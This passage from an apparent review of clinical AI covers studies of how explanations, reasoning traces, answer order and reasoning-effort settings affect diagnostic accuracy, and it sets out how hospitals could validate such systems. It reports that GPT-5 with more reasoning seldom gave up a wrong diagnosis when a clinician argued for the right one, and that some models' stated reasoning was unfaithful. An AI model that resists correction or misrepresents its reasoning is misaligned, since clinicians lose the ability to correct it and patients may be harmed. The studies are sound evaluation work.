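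The lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model made a prediction for each photograph and got ten right. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the model, a set of similar images, or a plain-language explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

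Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. When the AI was right, they raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma. The explanation generated by GPT-4V included the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a real warning sign of melanoma and sounds convincing to someone who has never examined a mole.

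Lay people's average accuracy still rose more with explanations (7.7 points) than with the prediction alone (4.8 points), because the AI was right so often. On these figures, adding an explanation to the prediction raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so it improves the average whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, although they had made the AI's mistakes more persuasive.

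The physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three diagnoses for each image, and the possibilities included eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and GPT-4V's explanation least (17.7), though the difference between the two was not significant.

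Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers describe the physicians as resilient. That claim is hard to assess, because a physician who would get nine images in ten wrong without the AI has little accuracy to lose. A physician who switched from a wrong diagnosis of eczema to the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease would get the same score, even though the AI had misled them. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, and it agrees with the mammography experiment, but it doesn't show that the physicians resisted most wrong suggestions.

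Explanations improved the physicians' calibration. Without AI, their confidence was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). With GPT-4V's explanations, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Better calibration could help even if accuracy doesn't improve, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are shaky can order a test or refer the patient. The estimate is imprecise because only about 38 physicians saw each format. The correlation also measures only whether confidence rises with accuracy, not whether the level of confidence is right. Doctors who felt 90% sure of their best diagnoses and 70% sure of their worst could have a high correlation and still be badly overconfident.

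Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the knowledge view of diagnosis. Costa Filho and colleagues suggested that judging a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. If so, written reasoning will protect doctors least on the cases where they most need help.

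### When the doctor knows something the model does not

A doctor at the bedside often has information that the software lacks. The breathless man's notes may not mention his legs, but the doctor can see that one is swollen. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of information that only they have. The 752 participants were lay people recruited online, and the task was hiring.

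Each participant saw job candidates with ratings for education and experience, and predicted whether the company would hire each one. After 20 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The AI, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so. For every candidate, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then predicted again. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a brief account of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a longer account.

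With the extra rating, accuracy rose by 18.2 points among participants who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 points among those who saw the longer version. Participants who saw reasoning also agreed with the AI more often once they had the extra rating, in about 81–82% of final decisions against 77.3%. Shortening the reasoning made little difference, so showing a few lines instead of a page would not solve the problem.

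The researchers conclude that the reasoning displaced people's own knowledge. That may be part of the explanation, but the gain is accuracy with the extra rating minus accuracy without it. Displayed reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the earlier rounds, when trusting the AI was sensible, which left less room for a gain. The increase in agreement afterwards is stronger evidence of excessive trust, though the effect is small, at about four percentage points.

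Doctors could be more or less susceptible than people hired for an online experiment. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts may be more confident in their own knowledge, but that medical jargon could make a model's reasoning more persuasive to them. Doctors would also have to notice for themselves that the model lacked a relevant fact, whereas the participants were told exactly what was missing.

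### Explanations for readers and actual traces

No participant in these three experiments read a model's raw reasoning trace. Spitzer's radiologists read step-by-step text that GPT-4 wrote because the prompt asked for it. In the hiring experiment, participants read a shortened and tidied version of Gemini's reasoning. The dermatology explanations were the furthest from a raw trace because GPT-4V wrote them to justify predictions that another model had already made, so they could reflect that model's reasoning only by luck.

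These differences could help or hinder a doctor judging the answer. A raw trace may contain false starts and doubts that a polished explanation leaves out, and a doctor might take them as a warning. But the trace may also be too long for doctors to read in full.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, came closer to testing real traces. In June 2025 they ran OpenAI's o3 on 315 cases that included images, once with tools such as literature search and once without. Three physicians compared the two sets of reasoning. They also ranked the final answers from both versions of o3 and from GPT-4o, which showed no reasoning. The version with tools came from ChatGPT's website, which displayed the model's reasoning and searches. OpenAI was not giving developers raw reasoning at about that time, so even these physicians may have read an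 edited version.

One case shows how visible reasoning can help a clinician judge an answer. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a fast but regular heartbeat of 194 beats a minute. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it also considered adenosine first, but then checked whether the drug was safe for someone with asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil. A physician can check that reasoning in a minute by looking up the guideline and confirming that the patient has asthma.

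The physicians judged the model's reasoning with tools trustworthy in 84% of cases. In 119 of those 265 cases, they trusted it mainly because it cited guidelines or research. They rejected 50 traces, 21 of them because the model kept returning to the same points or overthought the problem, which made the text unreliable and slow to read.

The physicians also ranked o3's answer first in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong (23.9%). Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but that label is too strong because the physicians had to rank three answers, so one came first even when all three were wrong. Ranking at random would have put o3's wrong answers first about a third of the time. The physicians ranked about 95% of its correct answers first, so their preferences tracked accuracy. However, they never diagnosed the cases themselves, so the study can't show whether reading the traces would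 have made their diagnoses better or worse.

Other studies have the same limitation. Zhan and colleagues asked clinicians to rate reasoning traces from 50 cases on several scales. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared 12 pairs of summarised traces and chose the one that gave them more confidence in the diagnostic process. High ratings show that doctors like a certain style of reasoning, but that style could also make wrong advice more convincing.

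No known trial compares clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without a model's actual reasoning traces. The closest is a small study in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), in which three clinicians (one junior, one mid-career and one senior) used an interface that showed a model's diagnostic steps. The researchers assessed the clinicians' accuracy and their opinion of the reasoning, and found that reviewing the retrieved evidence took time. Three clinicians are far too few to show how doctors in general would respond.

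### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's answer might protect against its errors better than explanations do, because it gives them an independent view to compare with the answer. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the dermatology results tentatively support this order, and that the AI could then suggest other conditions for the doctor to consider.

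The dermatology experiment compared the two orders. Half the participants made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Both groups ended with about the same accuracy. The researchers also counted how many people were "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. Seeing the AI's answer first increased that share by 19 percentage points among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations, the largest increase for any format.

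That figure is less alarming than it sounds because the experiment split 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order. Each had about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The definition also does not separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI entirely would still count as deferential if they could not diagnose the images it got wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse before they saw any AI advice.

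In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the AI or the physician judges a case first. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians worked through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 specially prompted for collaboration. In one group, the AI analysed the case first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then pasted these into the system along with the case. In a process close to deliberate reflection with a partner, the system produced a table of each side's diagnoses, with the evidence for and against them and comments on where the two disagreed.

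Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterward. The three-point difference between the groups after both had seen the AI was not significant, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference.

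Part of the improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from a second attempt, since doctors in the Bern trial gained about four points just by returning to their cases. A second attempt cannot explain the 85%, because physicians in that group answered only once, with the AI's help. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw it and fell in 12.

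The result does not refute the argument for committing first. GPT-4 averaged 87% by itself, so physicians who relied on it would usually have done well, which should favor letting the AI go first. Committing first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and the trial had too few such cases to test that. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare both orders in a trial that includes AI errors like those in the Pakistani trial, preferably at a realistic rate.

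Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough by itself. Participants in the hiring experiment always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and displayed reasoning still made them agree with it more. The benefit of an independent first opinion depends on what people do when the AI disagrees with it. They may discover which side is wrong if they go back to the patient, but if they simply defer, the first opinion has taken time without protecting anyone.

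Citations are another possible safeguard, and the physicians who read o3's reasoning evidently valued them. But a doctor can feel reassured by a reference without checking it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a dermatology study, physicians' belief that a citation supported the AI's answer predicted whether they deferred to it. The analysis of how they resisted wrong advice included only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so physicians may have judged a citation supportive because they already agreed with the answer. The researchers want designers to ensure that citations support an answer as well as they appear to, which would at least make a quick check less misleading.

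Some doctors now question whether human review improves the result. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. The averages in Everett's trial fit that pattern, although GPT-4's advantage over the physicians who used it was not significant. In a brief on diagnostic safety, AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

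Neither argument shows that hospitals should drop the review. The vignettes in these trials gave the physician and the model the same facts, but one of the main reasons to have a doctor review the answer is that the doctor may have information the model lacks. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may have found a swollen leg that was missing from the model's input, and can correct its answer. To keep the two opinions independent, the system should analyse the case before it receives the doctor's diagnosis. In a sample of cases from Everett's trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already received them, and 3% of the time when it had not.

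## Choosing how much a clinical model should reason

A hospital that wants an independent opinion from a model still has to decide how long the model should reason before giving it. The developer can fix the model at a fast or slow setting, or the clinician can choose for each question. Routing software can also send each question to a fast or slow mode based on its content, or developers can train the model to set its own reasoning effort.

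### What current products do

OpenEvidence, an AI search service for doctors, lets clinicians choose how much reasoning to use. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes the three versions on the company's platform. Osler, the default, answers in under five seconds, Sackett takes about 30 seconds, and Snow takes about five minutes. The company intends Snow for complex cases, such as patients with several competing conditions. TechTarget also reports that Sackett runs more searches than Osler and often asks for clarification, so DataNorth's *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models* (2026) can't be quite right that the three differ only in how long they think. If Snow proved more accurate than Osler, extra searching might be the reason.

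A doctor who never changes the setting always gets the fast version. This may make little difference. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model offered to free users in June 2026, did about as well as the company's Thinking models on its hardest health evaluations. But the improvements the report lists include recognising urgent cases, asking for context and explaining uncertainty, which are different skills from working out a difficult diagnosis.

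DeepConsult, which OpenEvidence released widely in July 2025, is the closest of these products to one that always reasons slowly. OpenEvidence presented it as an agent that researches a question while the physician sees the next patient or takes a break. Each run uses over 100 times as much computing power as a standard search and costs over 100 times as much, according to Healthcare Digital's *OpenEvidence*, so few companies could afford to answer every question this way.

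OpenAI has tried letting software choose how long a model reasons. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent harder questions to a version that reasoned for longer. The Decoder reports that the company then added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside the automatic one. With GPT-5.5, the Instant mode could still pass a question to Thinking, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show a trace when the reasoning was brief, so a doctor could not always tell which mode had answered. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* tells users to choose a thinking level themselves, from those their plan and workspace allow.

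Routing also makes test results harder to apply. Antaki and colleagues tested GPT-5 on eye questions through OpenAI's API, which bypassed the router. The model's scores therefore don't show how well ChatGPT would have answered a doctor who typed in the same questions.

Makers of clinical tools disclose little about how much their models reason. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists search, citations and documentation support, but not the model, reasoning mode or default effort. OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the model behind "Instant" can change as newer ones arrive. OpenEvidence does publish response times, which let doctors plan around the delay but don't show how much of it is spent on reasoning.

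### What a good choice would be worth

MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, did worse when told to think step by step. According to counts published by Sadanandan and Behzadan, it got 512 of 4,183 questions right only with reasoning and 750 right only without it. Reasoning made no difference to whether it got the other 2,921 right.

| How the system chooses | Right answers | Change from always answering directly |
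|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 2,261 (54.1%) | – |
| Always reasons | 2,023 (48.4%) | −5.7 points |
| Reasons on exactly the 512 questions where it helps | 2,773 (66.3%) | +12.2 points |
| Reasons on 60% of the 512 and 30% of the 750 | 2,343 (56.0%) | +2.0 points |
| Reasons on 70% of the 512 and 50% of the 750 | 2,244 (53.7%) | −0.4 points |

The last two rows are hypothetical, but they show how hard it is to select the right questions for reasoning. To break even, a selector must pick nearly one and a half times as large a share of the questions that reasoning would correct as of those it would spoil (750 ÷ 512 = 1.46), so a selector that is right more often than not can still lower accuracy.

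The 12.2 points are also an upper limit that no real selector could reach, and luck probably accounts for much of it. Reasoning corrected 512 of the model's 1,922 wrong first answers, or 27%, while picking one of the four options at random would have corrected about 480. The model was not answering at random, since it kept two thirds of its right answers, but a selector can't predict which corrections will come from luck.

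The calculation suggests a general rule. A model should reason for longer only if

chance of correcting an error × harm avoided > chance of creating an error × harm caused + harm from the delay

For MedGemma 4B on these questions, the chance of correcting an error was 12.2% and the chance of creating one was 17.9%. If all errors are equally harmful, reasoning fails the test even with no delay. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router that Guo and colleagues built on a similar principle. It learns to predict the gain from reasoning on each question, taking token use into account, and turns reasoning on only when that gain passes a threshold. A clinical version would also have to account for how harmful an error would be, because choosing the wrong antidote for a poisoning matters more than misnaming a nerve.

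High stakes alone don't justify more reasoning, because they usually increase the harm from both the errors it corrects and the errors it introduces. Bi and colleagues suggest keeping reasoning budgets above 512 tokens for critical diagnostic tasks, but that makes sense only if the extra tokens prevent more harm than they cause.

The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. If a model's direct answers are right 60% of the time, and reasoning corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, accuracy rises by 17 points. If its direct answers are right 95% of the time, the same rates lower accuracy by about two points. A better model would probably spoil fewer right answers too, but this needs to be checked.

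### Task type and stated difficulty

Task type is the easiest signal to obtain, because software can often identify whether a request concerns an image, a record or a written case before the model starts. The evidence for using it is fairly good for images, where Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting nearly always lowered scores. But a category such as "written case" includes both textbook pneumonia and diseases that take months to diagnose.

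A system can instead have a model judge how hard each question is. *Adaptive Memory and Reflection Multi-Agent System for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that labels questions as low, moderate or high in complexity. It sends simple recall questions through a short route and cases with competing diagnoses through drafting, critique and revision.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, tested a simpler version on four sets of medical questions. They told two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to decide whether a question needed reasoning and to answer directly if it didn't. Compared with always reasoning, this cut response time by 13–45%. Accuracy fell in six of the eight combinations of model and question set and rose in two, with an average loss of about half a percentage point. The largest gain was for Qwen on Spanish exam questions,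 where it answered 14 more of the 244 questions correctly, an increase of almost six percentage points.

That is a reasonable trade if time is short. However, Zhan and colleagues' main comparison was with always reasoning, and it left out always answering directly, which would have been faster. They assume that a model that can reason should recognise when it needs to. People often can't, as the overconfident students in Costa Filho's dermatology experiment showed.

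A larger test outside medicine, *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. Six models judged the difficulty of problems in mathematics, science and coding, then either reasoned or answered directly. This routing was more accurate than always reasoning for four models and less accurate for two. Accuracy fell from 36.4% with constant reasoning to 29.2% with routing for gpt-oss-20B, and from 51.5% to 39.2% for Seed-OSS-36B. These two models benefited most from reasoning, gaining 12 and 25 points over never reasoning. For the other four, never reasoning was either more accurate than always reasoning or within four points of it.

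gpt-oss-20B avoided that loss entirely by starting fast and switching to longer reasoning when it showed uncertainty. It scored 36.8% this way but used slightly more tokens than when it always reasoned. *PRIME* (2025) describes a similar medical system in which one agent answers quickly and another decides whether to start slow reasoning. Two medical experts reviewed the system's output on 100 exam questions and judged the second agent good at spotting when slow reasoning was necessary. Their judgement doesn't show how often slow reasoning then corrected the answer or made it worse.

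### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model that gives three different diagnoses for the same case is presumably unsure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. MedGemma 4B, for example, favoured the first option, choosing A in 52% of its step-by-step answers although A was right only 32% of the time. Asking again with the options in the same order would mostly reproduce that preference. When Sadanandan and Behzadan changed the order four times and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from an average of 45.1% to 49.0%. They suggest that a clinical system could decline to answer when its answers differ between orderings.

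Asking different models may work better than asking one model repeatedly, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the system accepts an answer if two models agree on it and consults a panel of four if they don't. On competition mathematics problems, it scored 70.0%, compared with 36.7% for sampling one model repeatedly at the same average cost. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was smaller (36.9% against 28.8%). Neither test was medical, and models trained on the same textbooks might well share misconceptions about a disease.

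Agreement is also weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), six models worked on clinical cases, and more consistent answers tended to come with less faithful reasoning (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the medical concepts they cited. Agreement could still help decide when a model should reason, because faithfulness is different from accuracy. But these results are a good reason not to present agreement among three models to a doctor as if three colleagues had each worked through the case.

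### Confidence

A model's confidence can mean a number it outputs or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and neither is necessarily reliable. AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis rose during consultations whether or not that diagnosis was right. A system that stopped reasoning once its confidence was high would therefore have stopped on many wrong answers.

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaThink-Med*, used confidence in training instead. Their model attempts each training question several times, and they score the question's difficulty as follows:

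difficulty = 1 − average of [correct × (1 − α × uncertainty)]

"Correct" is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, and α sets how much uncertainty counts. If α is 0.5 and two of four attempts are right, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, then each right attempt counts as 0.9 and the difficulty is 1 − 1.8/4 = 0.55. Training rewards short answers when the model gets an easy question right and longer reasoning when it gets a hard question wrong.

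On six sets of medical questions, a Qwen model's average reply shrank from 497 tokens to 106, while its accuracy rose by 0.25%. A Llama model's average reply shrank from 410 tokens to 64, and its accuracy fell by 1.13%. Both models still wrote more on harder sets of questions. Like the test by Zhan and colleagues, these results are mostly evidence that selection saves time, not that it prevents errors. Caldarella and colleagues found that methods which cut wasted reasoning did not stop models from abandoning right answers, so a shorter trace does not prove that the selector is better.

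*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) reports the closest medical test of the rule itself. Its router starts with the model's direct answer and compares it with four alternatives, which include reviewing a chain of reasoning and using retrieved evidence. It estimates each answer's chance of being right, then subtracts a quarter of the estimate's uncertainty as a penalty. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance for the direct answer and 76% for the reviewed answer, with an uncertainty of 8 points. The two-point penalty reduces the six-point gain to four, so the router switches to the reviewed answer. If the reviewed answer had only a 71% chance, the penalty would exceed the one-point gain and the router would keep the direct answer.

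Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the router averaged 78.9% across seven tests, and its worst score was 69.2%. The strongest competing method averaged 78.0% but fell to 54.6% on its worst test. This is useful evidence for keeping the direct answer unless there is a good reason to change it. However, four of the seven tests contained evidence or reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, which favours a cautious router. The router also produces all five answers before choosing one, so it saves no time. Zhang and colleagues tuned it to avoid overturning right answers in at least 70% of the corrupted cases, which still allows quite a few harmful switches, although they write that the design prevents them "by construction".

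### Do clinicians know when to slow down?

If clinicians choose how much the model reasons, they need to notice when a case needs more thought. Meyer and colleagues tested part of this ability in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013) by giving 118 American physicians two easier and two harder vignettes. Accuracy fell from 55% on the easier cases to 6% on the harder ones, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests.

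The doctors' confidence fell on the hard cases, but far too little to warn them. A doctor who felt 6.4 out of 10 sure would probably not guess that nearly everyone was getting the case wrong. The study included only two hard cases, both extremely hard, so it may exaggerate the problem for ordinary patients.

In other experiments, residents who revised their answers changed more from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This was true of Monteiro's residents, who tended to change their weaker diagnoses, and of residents taking the American certification examination. The Dublin students, who had to fill in a reflection table for every case, had no such net gain. The residents could choose which answers to revisit, which may explain part of the difference, but they also knew more medicine than the students.

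Doctors have some ability to choose which cases to revisit, but they mainly revisit those they already doubt, so they will miss errors they feel confident about. Choosing how much a model should reason is harder still, because a case that is easy for the doctor can be hard for the model. A radiologist may immediately recognise a fracture that the model would miss at any reasoning setting.

### An emergency, a complex case and a fact from a record

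No known trial has compared reasoning settings on real patients, so recommendations for practice have to be inferred from the rule and from tests of its parts.

In an emergency, the benefit of longer reasoning has to outweigh the harm caused by the delay. Suppose longer reasoning corrects the advice for four patients in 100 but makes it wrong for one, and all these errors are equally harmful. It prevents a net three errors, so the delay is worthwhile only if it does comparable harm to fewer than three patients in 100. A 30-second delay would usually be worthwhile, except during a cardiac arrest, but a five-minute delay often wouldn't be. For images, even a short delay is hard to justify on current evidence, since GPT-5 gained almost nothing from an extra 55 seconds per scan.

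For emergencies, the recommendation is to show a direct answer at once and spend the next few seconds checking it against the patient's allergies, medicines and conditions. This check matters because the standard drug can be wrong for a particular patient, as it was for the woman with asthma and a racing heart. In her case, o3 identified the problem only when it could search for a guideline. Longer reasoning can continue in the background, with an alert if it would change the treatment. Some ChatGPT replies already begin while the model is still reasoning. A doctor in an emergency department might act on the opening lines, so any later reversal has to be impossible to miss.

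In a complex outpatient case, by contrast, the patient may wait weeks for the next test, so a five-minute delay for computing does almost no clinical harm. Direct evidence shows that models trained to reason do better on medical exam questions at higher effort, and the gains appear larger on hard questions. There is much less evidence for patients with incomplete records. A slow setting is a sensible default for complex outpatient cases, provided the system first asks for missing facts.

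The system should also keep the fast answer and compare it with the slow one. Disagreement is a reason for the doctor to look again, but not to trust the slow answer automatically. When exactly one of MedGemma 4B's two answers was right, it was the slow one only 41% of the time. A model trained to reason should do better, and a hospital can measure this rate on its own cases.

When extracting a fact from a record, such as the latest potassium level, a model should answer directly and quote the line that contains the value, so that software or a nurse can check it in seconds. This recommendation rests mainly on the simplicity of the task, as the evidence is indirect. Step-by-step prompting lowered most models' average scores on clinical text, while trained reasoning raised them for the Qwen3 models, but neither result isolates simple extraction. There is more to work out if the record contradicts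 itself. When a discharge letter and a clinic note list different doses of the same drug, someone has to compare the dates and sources, and may have to ask the patient which tablets they actually take.

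## What has to be validated, and what regulators require

If a hospital runs one model differently for emergencies, complex cases and record searches, a good result in one use is a poor guide to the others. In the experiments so far, results changed with the model version, the reasoning mode, the effort limit, the router, the output format and the reader's experience. Validation therefore has to cover all of these together, in the combination that will occur in clinical use.

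### One model, three scores

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair are related, but their details point to different diagnoses. The model saw each case separately and earned credit for a pair only if it got both right, so giving the usual diagnosis every time would not be enough.

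| How the model ran | Pairs with both cases right |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, with reasoning turned off | 116 (53.5%) |
| Reasoning, with a limit of 3,000 tokens | 98 (45.2%) |
| The same reasoning, plus a second request to finish any missing answer | 138 (63.6%) |

The 53.5% measures the model's performance without a reasoning trace. The 45.2% measures how often it reached two correct answers by reasoning and delivered both before the token limit. In 94 of the 434 cases it delivered no usable answer, nearly always because it was still reasoning when it ran out of tokens. The 63.6% measures the model together with software that detects a missing answer, ends the reasoning and prompts the model for a diagnosis.

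Most of the missing answers were already in the traces. In 75 of the 94 unfinished cases, Adewuyi and colleagues found a sentence that gave a definite diagnosis, and in 67 of those the second request produced the same one. But finishing could change the answer. One trace gave juvenile arthritis, while the second request produced osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, which was correct. Another trace correctly gave heavy bleeding after birth due to a clotting disorder, but the finished answer left out the clotting disorder, and the grading software marked it wrong.

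A higher token limit would probably not have solved the problem. Between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, only eight more cases gained an answer. In a separate run with a longer limit, only 17 of the 204 traces without an answer at 3,000 tokens had one by 4,096.

A hospital would conclude that reasoning harms this model if it tested only the first two settings, but that reasoning helps if it tested only the first and third. Either conclusion would be correct for the settings tested. The absolute scores are less reliable, because they come from one family of models and one set of cases, and a language model graded the answers.

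### Comparing two settings on the same cases

The same 217 pairs went through both the direct setting and the limited-reasoning setting, so the results can be compared pair by pair:

| | Right with limited reasoning | Wrong with limited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when direct** | 85 | 31 |
| **Wrong when direct** | 13 | 88 |

Reasoning gained 13 pairs and lost 31. McNemar's test uses only these 44 pairs, because the 85 that both settings got right and the 88 that both got wrong cannot show which setting is better. If the settings were equally good, the expected split would be 22 to 22, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 31 would occur about 1% of the time (p = 0.0096).

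If the analysis ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of cases, the p-value would be about 0.08, and a hospital might dismiss an eight-point loss as chance.

The published counts are also enough to test the gap between 53.5% and 63.6%. The second request could add correct pairs but not remove any, because the software did not change finished answers. In the least favourable case, the completed version gained 53 pairs over direct answering and lost 31, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, so its advantage is unlikely to be chance. However, it had a much larger token allowance than the direct setting, so this compares two products rather than reasoning and direct answering on equal terms.

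### What the doctor types in

A configuration that does well by itself may do worse once a doctor adds an opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 reasoning variants of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant worked on every case in three ways: alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading version of that list. The misleading version lacked the right diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

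When the models worked alone, GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of its lists, compared with 70.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. With the misleading input, GPT-5 fell to 65.1% and Claude to 67.3%. Sixty-one cases are too few for a two-point difference to show that Claude is better, but GPT-5 no longer led, which a test of the models alone would not have predicted.

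Averaged across all 21 variants, the rate of including the right diagnosis fell 5.4 points with misleading input and rose 20.4 points with expert input. The gain is hard to interpret because the expert's list contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve by copying it. More reasoning cut GPT-5's loss under misleading input from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but it made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

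That protection also made the model much harder to correct when the simulated clinician argued against its diagnosis. Without reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 54.3% of the time and gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one 86.4% of the time. With more reasoning, it was harder to mislead, keeping the correct diagnosis 93.8% of the time, but it gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one only 26.3% of the time.

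Whether that is an improvement depends on who is usually right. Suppose that either the doctor or the model is right whenever they disagree. On these figures, the reasoning version ends up with the right diagnosis more often only if the doctor is wrong in more than about 60% of disagreements. A hospital might see that with new trainees but probably not with specialists. (The calculation is rough, because the version with reasoning also starts out right more often, so its disagreements involve different cases.)

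Lopez and colleagues also had clinicians rate how much harm each poor next step could do, then counted how many of those steps the models repeated. GPT-5 at high effort repeated 25.9% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. This figure overstates the danger of a single use, because a step counted even if it appeared in only one of the 20 runs. The model might also have suggested some of the steps without any prompting.

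Small changes in wording also mattered. When the input began with a statement that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading lists, but it did not reliably repeat fewer of the potentially fatal steps. Any line that an interface adds automatically is therefore part of the configuration. The experiments used prepared text in place of real clinicians, and no doctor acted on the output, so the study covers only the model's side of the exchange.

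### A validation sequence

No single study can test all of this, but a hospital or developer can do it in stages, starting with the cheapest.

The first stage is to run the candidate modes on the same cases and apply the paired test separately to each type of task, such as diagnosis from written cases, image reading and extraction from records, because a pooled result could hide a gain on one and a loss on another. The testers should fix the time and token limits beforehand, count a missing answer as a failure and report how many there were. Suppose two modes disagree on 20% of cases, and reasoning corrects a wrong answer in 12% and makes a right answer wrong in 8%. Detecting that four-point gain with 80% probability requires about 980 cases, while an eight-point gain requires about 240. Few hospitals could assemble 980 cases for every task, so developers or groups of hospitals would have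 to do much of this work.

The next stage is to read the cases in which reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. Such a reversal is harmful if the wrong answer could hurt the patient, as when MedGemma 4B switched to the wrong drug for organophosphate poisoning. Net accuracy can rise while harmful reversals become more common. A hospital could grade its reversals on the World Health Organization scale that Lopez and colleagues used, which runs from no harm to death. Two clinicians who rated the same 114 suggestions in that study agreed on 78% of them.

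If no fatal reversals occur in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. At 10,000 questions a year, a 1% rate would mean about 100 fatal reversals.

After that, clinicians should use the product on cases with planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial, but at a realistic rate. The main measures are the shares of wrong advice they reject and right advice they still accept. In some cases, the doctor should also enter a mistaken first impression, since that can change the advice. Realistic error rates make such trials expensive because many cases are needed to produce enough wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong and 50 doctors see 20 cases each, they will meet only 100 wrong answers. The share they reject would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way at best.

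The next step is a silent run, in which the system works on live cases but the staff treating the patients do not see its output. This is the first test on real notes, with their missing facts and contradictions. It also measures how long answers take at busy times, how often the router picks each mode and how many replies never finish. It cannot show how doctors will respond to the output, and the right diagnosis may remain uncertain for some patients, as it did in the AMIE study.

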